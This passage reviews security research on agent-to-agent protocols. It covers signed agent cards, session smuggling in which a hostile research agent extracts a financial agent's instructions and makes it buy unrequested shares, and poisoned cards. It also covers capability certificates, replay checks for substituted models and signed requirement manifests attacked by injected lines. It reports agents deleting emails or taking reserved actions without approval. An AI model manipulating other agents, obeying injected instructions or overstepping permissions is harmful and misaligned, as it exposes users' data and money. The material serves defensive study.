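Lotfi and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the specification. Every field that describes a skill is the publisher's own assertion, and a card signature confirms who published the assertion but doesn't show that it is true. An agent that advertises a skill it lacks can receive confidential data and return invented results without breaking any A2A rule. All these cases fall under f, the genuine but false statements.

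### Manipulation after the card has passed

The client reads the card once, but the conversation that follows can include many messages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two demonstrations in which a financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for market news. In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant's answers gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant added demands to the exchange, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that nobody had ordered. Both times the user also received the news summary, and would have seen nothing else in an ordinary chat window.

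Unit 42 calls this agent session smuggling. It had not seen the technique used in real attacks, and it does not consider it a flaw in A2A, because any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation has the same weakness. Unlike a poisoned card, a hostile agent can adapt each message to the previous answer. Unit 42 recommends signed cards against impersonation but concedes that they don't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. Signing every message would not help either, because the messages do come from the agent the client chose.

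Unit 42, LevelBlue and Keysight all sell security products or services, and each reports attacks on a system it built for the purpose. Their demonstrations are useful as proof that such attacks are possible.

Two of the flaws that *A2ABreak* describes also involve parties with a valid login. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, but the standard does not tie a context to the client that opened it. Any other authenticated client that learns the identifier can add a task to the context, receive an answer based on the first client's history, and leave text that affects later answers. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which client owns each context and reject all others.

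The other flaw appears when agents delegate in a chain. If the user's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, each agent knows only its immediate caller. When the third needs a password or an approval, its request travels back up the chain and looks to the user like a request from their own agent. A dishonest agent in the middle can keep any credentials that pass through it. Even if every card in the chain has a valid signature, no one can tell from the cards which agent made the request.

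### Whether a named signer helps

A defender of signing can still argue that a signature at least identifies a responsible party, which gives a company a reason to be careful and a victim someone to pursue. Unit 42 makes a similar argument when it says signed cards create an auditable, tamper-evident record.

The argument works well for a poisoned card like the one in Keysight's test. The harmful text is in the card, so a client that keeps a copy has evidence that the signer cannot easily disown. But the key must belong to an organisation that the victim can identify and reach, so a signature from a key newly created for a shell company would be of little use.

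In the other cases the signed card is weaker evidence. Unit 42's hostile instructions were in the messages, which A2A leaves unsigned, so the card's signature doesn't cover them. The client's own log would show what it received, but the other side could dispute it. If an agent has hidden functions, the victim would have to prove how the remote program behaved, and the card would show only what the agent's owner had promised. In a delegation chain, the victim may never have seen the card of the agent at fault. And if an intruder has taken over an honest company's agent, the signature identifies the company, which is also a victim.

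Naming a signer may therefore deter established companies from lying in their cards, which would reduce f somewhat. Neither the vendors' tests nor the two academic studies measured this effect.

### Measures beyond the signature

An operator can keep a list of permitted issuers. Under the strict policy in JACS, a client admits only agents whose signer is in its own trust store, so it rejects a validly signed card from any other signer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that the operator must also decide where keys come from, which algorithms to allow and what to do after a revocation. LevelBlue's rogue agent would not get onto a carefully kept list, or would at least have to pass a human review first. But the office would lose the open discovery that A2A is meant to provide, and it would wrongly refuse every good supplier not yet on the list. A listed agent can also go bad later.

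Agents would choose a delegate by fixed ability codes instead of prose descriptions. For example, the toner trade could agree on one code for taking orders and another for repairs. An ordinary program could then find every agent with the right code and rank them by price or past performance, so a boastful description would have no influence. A dishonest agent could still claim every code on the list. Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign each sensitive skill, a step towards certificates of ability. An organization would also have to maintain the codes, and unusual tasks would not fit them.

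Keeping card text out of the model's instructions directly addresses poisoned cards. Marking the text as untrusted data in the prompt is a weak form of this, because the model still processes it. In a stricter form, code reads the card and gives the model only a short label that the operator wrote, such as "toner supplier 3". The instruction in Keysight's card would then never have reached the model. The operator can also limit where tools may send data, so that the booking details could go only to an approved address even if the model had processed the poisoned text.

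These steps do little against manipulation in a session, because the client's model has to read the remote agent's replies to use them. Unit 42 mainly recommends having a person confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. It also suggests comparing each incoming instruction with the user's original request and ending the session when the two no longer match. Because the program has to compare meanings, it will sometimes end legitimate sessions and sometimes miss manipulation. A simple rule that withholds the share-buying tool while the agent handles a request for news would have prevented the share purchase.

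Li and colleagues tested one added defence, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs. They tested it against four attacks on A2A systems, but not against the two that involve cards. Between 23 and 48 per cent of attempts to make an agent fetch internal data still succeeded, as did more than 90 per cent of attempts to insert a script into a result. There are no comparable figures yet for permitted-issuer lists, ability codes or hidden card text.

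## Certificates of an agent's abilities and tools

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign each sensitive skill, so that someone other than the agent's owner vouches for it. The third party can list an agent's tools, and a program can later compare that list with the tools in use. Measuring how well the agent uses them requires a test. A signed test result predicts good work only if the test resembled the buyer's tasks and the agent has not changed since.

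### Tools acquired after certification

Suppose an organisation certifies an agent to write code and run unit tests, and the agent later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. It can now send data to outside sites, but its credential is still valid because its name and key haven't changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a single-author company preprint (Zhou, 2026), calls this silent capability escalation. An agent's tools determine what it can do and seldom change. Its conversation, which determines what it chooses to do, changes with every message. A language model processes both as text, but the software around it can tell them apart and require a new authorisation only when the tools change.

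Zhou's certificate extends X.509, the format used for website certificates. It names the model's provider and version, limits what the agent may delegate, and contains a hash of the tool list. The issuer lists each tool's identifier, version, permissions and source-code hash, puts the list into canonical form, and hashes it. Before granting access, the verifier repeats the calculation on the agent's current tools and refuses if the result differs from the hash in the certificate. Adding a new browser or changing the code behind an existing tool name changes the result, but starting a new conversation does not.

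The comparison is exact, but for closed-source tools the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change the program without changing the hash. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou suggests accepting any version within a range, which saves work but allows code that nobody had seen when the certificate was signed. Zhou acknowledges that the list of tools is almost uninformative if one of them runs arbitrary code, because the agent can write whatever else it needs.

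The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. In the privacy-preserving version of the design, the agent computes the digest itself, so a hijacked agent could report the tools it was certified with instead of the ones it has now. A proxy that every tool call must pass through would largely prevent this, and Zhou built one for MCP.

### Replaying a model's outputs

A certificate can name one model while the operator runs a cheaper or altered one under the same key. To detect this in Zhou's method, an auditor runs the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compares the result with the agent's original output. The main measure is the number of character positions at which the two texts match, divided by the length of the longer text. If the score falls below a threshold, the auditor records a violation. The measure is strict because one extra word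 near the start shifts all later text out of alignment.

Suppose a substituted model would fail a share p of such checks. It passes n independent checks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If an agent has passed all n, an auditor who accepts a 1 per cent risk of error can conclude that

p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n).

The upper limit on how often the model deviates is about 9 per cent after 50 passes and 2.3 per cent after 200. The formula requires the checks to be a random sample of the agent's real work. It doesn't limit how much harm the deviations do, and a thief might need only one payment in a thousand.

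The honest model also has to pass. If it passed each check with a probability of 90 per cent (an invented figure), it would get through 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Zhou's own measurements suggest that many models would do worse. With the temperature at zero, nine models from seven providers answered the same prompts repeatedly. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched its own earlier outputs at 0.987 on average, Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.823, GPT-4.1 at 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 at 0.169. Outputs from different models matched at 0.114. (Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten runs each, which would make 9,000 calls, but counts 5,400.)

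At the best single threshold for this measure, the rates of rejecting the right model and accepting a wrong one add up to about 43 per cent per comparison. For prose, Zhou sets the threshold at 0.10. The average score between different models is 0.114, so a substitute with an average score would pass, although Zhou states that this average is well below the threshold. Zhou also proposes flagging an output if any of four similarity measures is too low. This catches more substitutes but also flags more honest agents.

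Replay did better against deliberate tampering. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three small open models, and replay detected the altered versions in about 99 per cent of tests. The training had also changed their ordinary answers, which made them easy to spot. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could avoid this.

Replay gets harder when agents work in a chain. If one agent's output cannot be checked, later agents may have processed bad input correctly, and replaying them would not reveal the error. Zhou therefore wants models with repeatable outputs in the middle of a chain. Hardware evidence of which program ran is an alternative, though it is available for few hosted models. Either method can show only that the declared model produced the output, which may still be poor.

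### Records signed by both sides

Zhou's design also covers the messages that A2A leaves unsigned. It adds a ledger with a separate record for each exchange between two agents. Each record contains hashes of the input, the output, both agents' certificates and the previous record, and both agents sign it. If the shop's agent changed a wholesaler's prices, the wholesaler's signature on the original hash would expose the change.

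The ledger also supports replay, because an agent under investigation cannot make up an input when the sender has signed the real one. Two dishonest agents can still sign a false record together. The ledger does not stop prompt injection either, but it can help investigators find where the hostile text entered.

### What the tests and proofs covered

Zhou tested the design on a research assistant made of a coordinator and four specialist agents, all using Claude models. The system detected all seven staged attacks, while ordinary OAuth logins and a standard logging system detected none. This comparison favors the design because six of the attacks created a mismatch in a tool list, a certificate or a log, and the other systems have nothing to compare these with.

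Only one attack required replay to detect it. An agent with a correct certificate returned text the attacker had written, which did not match the declared model's output at all. The test's threshold of 0.85 was higher than Claude Sonnet 4's average match with itself, so an honest agent could easily have failed. Zhou reports no false alarms in 90 clean runs and about 10 milliseconds of overhead on a one-minute task. Rerunning a model takes far longer than 10 milliseconds, so the overhead figure excludes replay, and the false-alarm figure probably does too.

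Nine more attacks were automated unit tests, which Zhou says check the algorithms, not their resistance to real attackers. The proofs assume, as is usual, that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. They also assume that the ledger's operator leaves no records out and that every person, organisation and certificate authority in the system is uncompromised, so they do not cover a bribed clerk who certifies the wrong agent. Zhou did not measure how well the agents did their tasks, so there is no evidence yet that certified agents do better work.

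### A benchmark score inside a credential

*AgentDID*, from April 2026, comes closer to certifying quality, because its credentials can include test results. Before signing, an issuer confirms who controls the agent, checks newly generated text for the claimed model's watermark, calls each tool the agent declares, and then runs standard benchmarks. The sample credential in *AgentDID* gives a score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents. The score is the unweighted average of the results for planning (0.82), web shopping (0.75), work in an operating system (0.68) and lateral thinking (0.89).

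A genuine score can mislead a buyer. Most of the buyer's tasks may be of the kind the agent does worst. The operator may have changed the model or the prompt since the test, which does not change the agent's identifier. The websites and tools involved in the test may also have changed since then. The sample credential includes the benchmark's version and a link to the full report, but it has no field for the model version, the prompt or the test date. A program that checked only the credential could not detect any of these problems.

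The issuer may also have a reason to be generous, although *AgentDID* assumes that issuers are honest. Suppose an agent completes 74 per cent of tasks in the long run and its owner pays for a test of 200 tasks. Chance typically moves the score by about three percentage points either way, so if the agent took the test ten times, its best score would be around 79 per cent. The issuer could sign that score without inventing anything. Agents also choose which credentials to show, so they can withhold bad scores.

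*AgentDID* adds a small live task that the buyer's agent sends just before the work starts, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing a hash. The task shows that the other agent is online and its tools respond, but it is so easy that it can't distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. The evaluation measured cost, speed and capacity, but not whether agents with higher scores did better work. A full exchange took about 13.5 seconds.

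### From 0.785 to 0.60

In this example, the 0.785 and the four scores behind it come from the sample credential and everything else is invented. An office has 1,000 tasks a month, 70 per cent of them in an operating system and 30 per cent on shopping sites. If the scores are shares of tasks completed, an office that goes by the 0.785 expects 215 failures. Its own mix of tasks gives

0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.701,

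or about 299 failures. The office could have worked this out in advance, because the credential lists the four scores separately.

No mix of these tasks can bring the result below 0.68, the lowest of the four scores, so any further drop has another cause. Here the operator has moved the agent to a cheaper model and shortened its prompt since the test. It now completes 57 per cent of the operating-system tasks and 67 per cent of the shopping tasks:

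0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.60.

The office gets 400 failures, nearly twice what it expected. If a failed task costs twice what a completed one is worth, delegating is profitable only when the agent completes more than two-thirds of its tasks. The credential made the agent look worth hiring, but the office loses money by using the agent. The signature is valid, so the mistake counts under f in the error account, which covers genuine but false statements.

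### Behaviour at the edge of a declared ability

Benchmarks mostly test an agent on tasks it is meant to do, but buyers also send requests that fall just outside its abilities. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a program that generates test questions from an agent's card. For a weather agent whose card offers current conditions, a question about the weather in Paris is within scope, and a request to schedule a meeting is clearly outside it. A question about how much snow Boston got last winter is a near miss, because it sounds like a weather question but needs historical records.

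AgentTrust uses a language model to score how well each reply stays within the agent's declared abilities. When the agent's internals are open to inspection, AgentTrust also checks the log of tool calls, which can reveal violations that are not visible in the reply. For instance, an agent may call a tool it never declared and then politely refuse the request, in which case AgentTrust reduces its whole trust score to zero. An agent may also answer a question about today's weather in Tokyo from its training instead of looking it up. A hash of the tool list would not detect this, because the agent had the right tool but did not use it.

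Red Hat found that agents most often stepped outside their declared role when a request beyond that role shared vocabulary with something they could do. The pattern is plausible, but Red Hat doesn't report the number of agents or questions or the violation rates, so its strength is unknown. Red Hat also warns that the judging model may share the tested agent's blind spots, and that a small set of questions may never trigger a rarely used tool. The tests cover only single exchanges and measure whether an agent stays within its declared role, which it can do while giving wrong forecasts.

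### Who acts and how reliably

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse in a single credential. An identity credential establishes which agent is acting and on whose authority. A reliability profile is a claim that the agent works reliably within stated limits: how much it does without a person, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

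The profile belongs to one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its software, tools, access rights and owner. It expires after a set period and lists changes that cancel it earlier. In one of the draft's examples, a bank's agent handles payment exceptions. The agent's credential refers to its profile, so a payments platform can confirm which deployment is calling and what it may do. When the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent. In the office's example, the same rule would have withdrawn the 0.785 figure on the day the operator changed the model.

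Hsu and colleagues also set minimum conditions that a good average cannot offset, such as no attempt at a prohibited action. They define three levels of evidence. At the first, the institution only compiles its own documents and settings; at the second, it tests the agent; at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Parts of a profile can have different levels, and the lowest becomes the headline level. A profile at any level can carry a valid signature, so a relying agent has to check the level as well.

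Hsu and colleagues' proposal is a working draft without pilot results. They do not specify who would qualify as an independent assessor or which conflict-of-interest rules would apply, so an issuer could still be paid by the subject it certifies. They also concede that an agent can change between tests and that a test setting lacks some of the complexity of real work.

An office that hires an outside agent can reduce this last problem by testing the agent on a sample of the office's own tasks. In the invented example, the agent would complete about 30 of 50 trial tasks. An agent with a true completion rate of 78.5 per cent would complete so few well under 1 per cent of the time.

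## Signed lists of requirements in hand-offs between agents

A well-tested agent still does the wrong work if the office's requirements never reach it. When an agent splits a request among several others, each usually sees only a hand-off, a message that another agent wrote, and requirements can disappear or change along the way. One remedy is a manifest of requirements that ordinary code signs at the start and compares with the final decision. In an experiment from November 2026, signed manifests sharply reduced harmful decisions. Less than half of the reduction came from the signature, and the remaining errors came from manifests that were already wrong when the code signed them.

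### Requirements lost without an attacker

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how often agents lose facts that matter under a bank's rules. They tested three arrangements on 100 variants of a customer-checking task: a single agent, a pipeline of three agents that each saw only the previous one's summary, and an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) with subagents. In the hardest tasks, a fact had to cross two hand-offs to reach the agent that needed it. With Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, the pipeline lost 9 of 16 such facts and the orchestrator's team lost 22 of 26. With GPT-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost 1 of 30 and the orchestrator's team lost 1 of 18.

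The losses caused both missed checks and false alarms. The agents failed to screen a company's hidden owner when the information about that owner was lost. They also raised a false alarm about a customer after losing the mismatch in birth date and nationality that showed the customer was not a listed politician.

The single agent lost no facts, but only because it had no hand-offs. Li and Wang searched the hand-offs for preset keywords, so a reworded fact may have counted as lost. Only 8 of 596 runs finished the task within the rules, so the experiment does not show that a bank would do better with a single agent.

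Summaries tend to drop rules before they drop facts. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, limited hand-offs to 25 words and scored what survived from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.997 for the facts but 0.690 for the phrases that restricted their use. A rule can also stay in the text but no longer read as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a hand-off that mentions a missing approval but calls it a formality, after which the next agent goes ahead. Repeated compression weakened or removed 97.2 per cent of such blocking conditions. Restoring the full condition to a set of damaged hand-offs reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2 per cent to zero.

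The same thing happens when a single agent summarises its own long conversation to save space. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. It deleted none before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. Across their wider tests, summaries kept 17 per cent of such instructions on average, while a separate list of instructions kept over 90 per cent.

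None of these studies involved an attacker. A signature would not have prevented the losses, because the sender itself left out or weakened the requirement.

### From a request to a manifest

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this kind of loss from deliberate tampering. In their experiment, only the orchestrator reads the user's request. It writes a hand-off, which a relay delivers to two workers and a merger. Each worker proposes values for its own settings, and the merger combines the proposals into a final decision. The system then commits the decision (puts it into effect) unless a check stops it.

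One of the tasks is a fictional request for access to a computer system, with three on/off settings. Worker A proposes values for admin rights and the security review, and worker B for vendor access. The request contains two rules:

- If admin rights are on, the security review must be on.
- If the security review is on, vendor access must be off.

The request also lists preferences to follow where the rules allow: admin rights on, vendor access on, and security review off. It mixes all this with background sentences and a withdrawn draft rule that the orchestrator should ignore.

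To make a manifest, the orchestrator copies each rule word for word and adds a condition that a program can test. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the condition for the second rule is

security review = 1 ⇒ vendor access = 0.

Code then drops any item whose quote does not appear in the request or whose condition it cannot parse. It adds a task identifier and a single-use number to the list, puts the list into canonical form and signs it with a key that no model can access.

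Suppose the merger overlooks the second rule and follows the preferences in the order listed. It grants admin rights, turns on the security review because the first rule requires it, and turns on vendor access. The verifier checks these values against the conditions, finds the second condition false and returns it to the merger, which gets one chance to repair its decision. If the merger turns vendor access off, the decision passes. If the repaired decision still breaks a condition, the system abstains.

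A dishonest relay could rewrite the second rule as advice, with a condition that any decision meets. If the manifest is unsigned, the verifier tests the decision against the forged condition and accepts it. A signature would no longer match the altered manifest, so the system would stop before the workers start.

Instead of a true signature, the original runs used a simpler tag made with a secret key that the signing and checking code shared. Anyone who can check the tag can also make one, so it can't show an outsider who signed. Chen and colleagues later replayed the 832 recorded checks with true signatures, and each check got the same verdict as before.

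### Six hand-offs under five conditions

The study compared three hand-offs that used manifests with three simpler ones. In the simplest, the orchestrator wrote free text and nobody checked the merger's decision. The second put the requirements into a JSON file, also without a check. The third used the same JSON file, but a language model approved or flagged the decision. The three hand-offs with manifests all used a code check. One manifest was unsigned, one was signed, and one was a signed "oracle" manifest that the researchers built from the correct answers.

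The researchers ran each hand-off under five conditions. In one, nothing interfered. In another, a language model acting as the relay shortened the hand-off to at most 120 words. The other three were attacks: the relay altered a rule, one worker received a tool result with a false notice that the rule had changed, or the merger received a tool result with a false notice that the rule was optional. Across 48 tasks, this made 1,440 runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses and analysis before making any model calls.

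A committed decision is an unsafe commit if it breaks at least one of the user's original rules, and a conformant commit if it satisfies all of them. Both numbers matter because a system that always abstained would have no unsafe commits but would be useless. The table gives unsafe commits as a percentage of runs.

| Hand-off | No interference | Shortened | Rule altered in transit | False result to a worker | False result to the merger |
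|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Structured | 56.2 | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Structured, model checks | 18.8 | 16.7 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Unsigned manifest, code checks | 14.6 | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed manifest, code checks | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed oracle manifest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### Separating checking from signing

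Averaged over the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4 per cent with structured hand-offs to 9.0 per cent with signed manifests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 51.4 to 69.4 points. Two things changed between these hand-offs, however: code began to check decisions, and it began to sign the list. The unsigned manifest separates them. Its average under attack is 35.4 per cent, so

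69.4 − 35.4 = 34.0 points come from checking, and

35.4 − 9.0 = 26.4 points come from signing.

Signing reduced unsafe commits only when the manifest was altered in transit, where the rate fell from 79.2 per cent to zero. With false tool results, signed and unsigned manifests had identical rates. Checking decisions was more effective against false tool results than against alteration. It lowered the rate by 50.0 percentage points when the false result went to a worker and by 39.6 when it went to the merger, but by only 12.5 when the manifest was altered, because the verifier was testing decisions against the forged rule.

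Any change to a signed manifest breaks the signature, so the zero was expected. The experiment did measure how often the agents acted on a forged rule when nothing stopped them.

The split also depends on which effect is subtracted first. The study did not test hand-offs that were signed but unchecked. If signing alone had stopped every altered structured hand-off, the average would have fallen from 69.4 to 38.9 per cent, so signing would account for 30.5 points and checking for 29.9. In either order, the two contribute roughly equally when a third of the attacks are alterations in transit.

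The experimenters chose that share. With no attacker, the rates are 56.2 per cent for structured hand-offs and 14.6 per cent for manifests, signed or unsigned, so signing adds nothing. If an attacker altered one hand-off in 100 and nothing else went wrong in transit, signing would lower the overall rate by about 0.8 percentage points and checking would lower it by about 41.

### Fewer errors, but no more correct decisions

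Without an attacker, agents using structured hand-offs got 21 of 48 tasks right and 27 wrong. With signed manifests, they again got 21 right but only 7 wrong; they abstained on 19 (39.6 per cent), and one run failed. The check turned most wrong decisions into refusals but did not make the agents better at the task. With an unsigned manifest, 64.6 per cent of the merger's first decisions broke a rule.

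For access rights or payments, this is a good exchange, because a person can deal with a refusal more easily than with a wrongly opened account. It also didn't reduce correct completions here, as 43.8 per cent of runs ended in a correct completion with either hand-off. Over all five conditions, the rate of correct completion was 0.4 points lower with signed manifests, but the interval around that figure runs from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 13.3, so the results don't rule out a real loss.

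When messages were altered in transit, the system with signed manifests abstained in 47 of 48 runs and completed none. An attacker who controls the relay can't get a forged rule accepted, but can stop all work.

When an honest relay model shortened the hand-off, the receiving code refused only 2.1 per cent of signed manifests, a lower rate than the garbled credentials in the Berlin experiment might suggest. The relay had been instructed to keep the format, however, and Chen and colleagues expect a more aggressive summariser to break more manifests.

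### Code or a language model as the checker

In the runs with signed manifests, a language model given the same information as the verifier's code also judged each first decision, but its verdict had no effect. Of the 61 first decisions that broke a rule after a false tool result, the code caught 48 (78.7 per cent) and the model caught 36 (59.0 per cent). On 28 decisions that broke no rule, the model raised 12 more false alarms than the code. The code tests every condition exactly, so it can miss a violation only if the manifest omits or misstates the rule. All 13 of its misses therefore came from errors made before signing.

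A model checker does better than this comparison suggests. Without an attacker, structured hand-offs with a model checker had an unsafe rate of 18.8 per cent, close to the 14.6 per cent for manifests. Averaged over the attacks, their unsafe rate was 29.2 per cent, lower than the 35.4 per cent for unsigned manifests, because the code that checks a manifest enforces a forged rule exactly as written. Replacing a model checker with code can therefore make a system easier to deceive if nothing protects the list that the code relies on. A stronger model or a better prompt might also narrow the gap between the two checkers.

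*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) compared code and a model as checks on whole messages. Its method needs no keys. The sender transmits a message along several routes, such as different message services. With five routes, three carry the full text and its digest, and two carry only the digest. The recipient accepts the message if most routes deliver the same digest. An attacker who controls a route can change the text and recompute the digest, so the protection depends entirely on most routes being free of attackers. No attack succeeded when attackers controlled two of the five routes, but every attack succeeded when they controlled three.

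These outcomes follow from the voting rule. Whether real routes fail independently remains an open question, which the experiment could not test because all its routes shared one backend. In an invented example, if each of five independent routes has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, an attacker gets a majority about 0.12 per cent of the time, but this rises to 5 per cent if all five depend on one provider with that same chance. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that signatures protect better, because they expose a change even on a single route, and recommend them wherever agents already have keys.

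In their tests across different arrangements of agents, a language model that judged each message also brought successful attacks close to zero. However, it blocked up to 44.2 per cent of harmless outputs with the toolkit CAMEL, but none with AutoGen. In a separate test with a commercial model, it used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system. That ratio varies greatly between systems, and the deciding model checker in Chen and colleagues' study raised token use by only about half. In both studies, checks by code used fewer tokens and were less prone to false alarms.

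### Models that rarely break rules

Qwen3-8B broke rules so often that almost any check would have helped. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two other small models, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI and gemma-4-12b from Google, with 36 tasks each. The table shows the percentage of runs with unsafe commits, except in the last column, which shows the percentage with conformant commits when there was no attacker.

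| Model and hand-off | Unsafe, no interference | Unsafe, rule altered | Unsafe, false result to a worker | Conformant, no interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, structured | 2.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, unsigned manifest | 11.1 | 50.0 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, signed manifest | 11.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 63.9 |
| gemma-4-12b, structured | 8.3 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 91.7 |
| gemma-4-12b, unsigned manifest | 16.7 | 91.7 | 16.7 | 77.8 |
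| gemma-4-12b, signed manifest | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 77.8 |

Signing again stopped every altered rule. But without an attacker, both models did slightly worse with manifests than with plain structured hand-offs, likely because the verifier enforced rules that the orchestrator had copied or translated wrongly. The difference was only three runs out of 36 for each model, and the team did not test it statistically.

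The loss of correct completions is larger. With gpt-oss-20b, they fell from 35 of 36 tasks to 23. In eight tasks the orchestrator produced no usable manifest because the code either dropped every item or could not parse the output. Three of these failures came from an output format the parsing rules did not cover, so better software would recover some of the loss.

The earlier subtraction gives a very different split between checking and signing for gemma-4-12b. Averaged over the two attacks, the rate of unsafe commits was 51.4 per cent with structured hand-offs, 54.2 per cent with unsigned manifests and 8.3 per cent with signed ones, so the whole reduction comes from signing rather than checking. A small trial of GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, followed the same pattern. In 12 tasks without an attacker, the model made no unsafe commits with structured hand-offs and one with signed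 manifests. When the relay altered a rule, the model made seven with structured hand-offs and none with signed manifests.

The value of each part therefore depends on the model. Checking is useful when agents often break rules they have received correctly. When they rarely break them, the manifest mainly protects against tampering, and errors in the manifest itself become the larger everyday risk.

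### Errors made before signing

The oracle manifest shows how much of the remaining risk comes from extraction, the orchestrator's step of turning a request into a list. With a correct list, Qwen3-8B made no unsafe commits under any condition, against an average of 11.2 per cent with the lists it wrote itself. This result is almost guaranteed, because the code then tests exactly what the user asked for. When there was no attacker, correct completions also rose from 43.8 to 60.4 per cent, so bad lists had been causing needless refusals as well as unsafe decisions.

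Most of Qwen3-8B's mistakes came with a genuine quote. Of the 139 items that passed the code's filter in runs without an attacker, 54 were preferences that the orchestrator had marked as mandatory. If it marks both "admin rights on" and "vendor access on" as mandatory in the access task, the system has to abstain because no decision can meet every item. Admin rights require the security review, which rules out vendor access.

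A wrong condition can be worse. Suppose the orchestrator quotes the second rule correctly but reverses its condition, requiring the security review whenever vendor access is off. A decision to turn all three settings on now passes, although it breaks the quoted rule. The signature is valid, so the error counts towards f in the error account, the genuine but false statements.

*Facts Without Rules* reports a similar result for unsigned lists. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a correct machine-readable list of who may see each fact, GPT-5-mini leaked protected facts in none of 48 cases, but it leaked them in 44 when the entries were reversed.

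An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues added one line to the text that the orchestrator read before it wrote the manifest. Depending on the template, the line withdrew a rule, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. In an office, such a line could arrive in a supplier's email that someone forwards with a request. The quote filter offers little protection because the injected line is part of the text the filter searches for quotes.

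Unsafe commits with signed manifests rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent for gemma-4-12b. In all of these commits, the manifest was already corrupt when the code signed it. Signed payment mandates are also vulnerable to corruption before signing.

With gpt-oss-20b, unsigned manifests did worse than signed ones under this attack, at 80.6 against 63.9 per cent. The model apparently behaved differently because of whether the later prompts showed the signature tag, which was the only difference between them. Signing itself can't explain the gap, because both versions contained the same corrupt list. Differences of this size elsewhere in the study therefore warrant caution.

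### Checks before the signature

Chen and colleagues propose eight rules for the step between extraction and signing, and built a gate, a program that applies six of them. The gate signs a manifest only if each quoted rule contains a word of obligation such as "must", every sentence in the request with such a word has a valid item in the manifest, and each condition mentions the settings named in its quote.

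The team ran the gate on the recorded manifests, so they needed no new model calls. The table gives percentages of runs, except for the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Unsafe after injection | Unsafe after injection, with gate | Benign requests refused | Change in correct benign completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5 | 0.0 | 45.8 | −8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.9 | 0.0 | 11.1 | −2.8 |
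| gemma-4-12b | 97.2 | 0.0 | 22.2 | 0.0 |

The gate refused 22 benign requests for Qwen3-8B, but only four of them would otherwise have ended in a correct decision. Seven would have ended in an unsafe commit, and eleven had already failed or ended in abstention. The search for uncovered obligations accounted for most of the gate's effect, and all 76 manifests behind the unsafe commits failed it. Marking which text came from the user and which was forwarded did not change any of the gate's decisions.

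The zeros are a best case, because the researchers designed the gate after seeing the attack results and took some of its word lists from the attack templates. The same program generated both the test requests and the requests they used to tune the gate. They did not test paraphrased attacks or attackers who adapt to the gate. They also left out two of their own rules, one for having a person confirm requirements with irreversible effects and one for recording the checks so that others can repeat them.

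Another approach is to check each action against the original request before taking it. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved certain actions, such as sending a payment. As the hierarchy of agents grew from one level to three, the share of tasks with an unauthorised action rose from 2.7 to 19.8 per cent. Comparing every pending action with the user's request reduced these errors for all six model configurations and lowered the amount of completed work by 1.6 points overall. Passing a permission policy from agent to agent lowered it by up to 36.3 points, because the policy blocked actions that the tasks required. A signed manifest also travels with the work, so it may cause similar losses in longer chains than the one in Chen and colleagues' study. But checking against the request doesn't help if an attacker has already added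 a line to it.

### From small tasks to real requests

Each task in Chen and colleagues' study had three settings and two rules, and a program wrote every request. The rules were complete sentences that are easy to translate into conditions. In the toner purchase, "no more than forty cartridges" would be as easy to translate, but an orchestrator given "Recycled, if the quality is decent" would have to drop the second half or invent a threshold for it. The team did not test how much of the benefit remains when code can check that a quote is genuine but cannot test its meaning.

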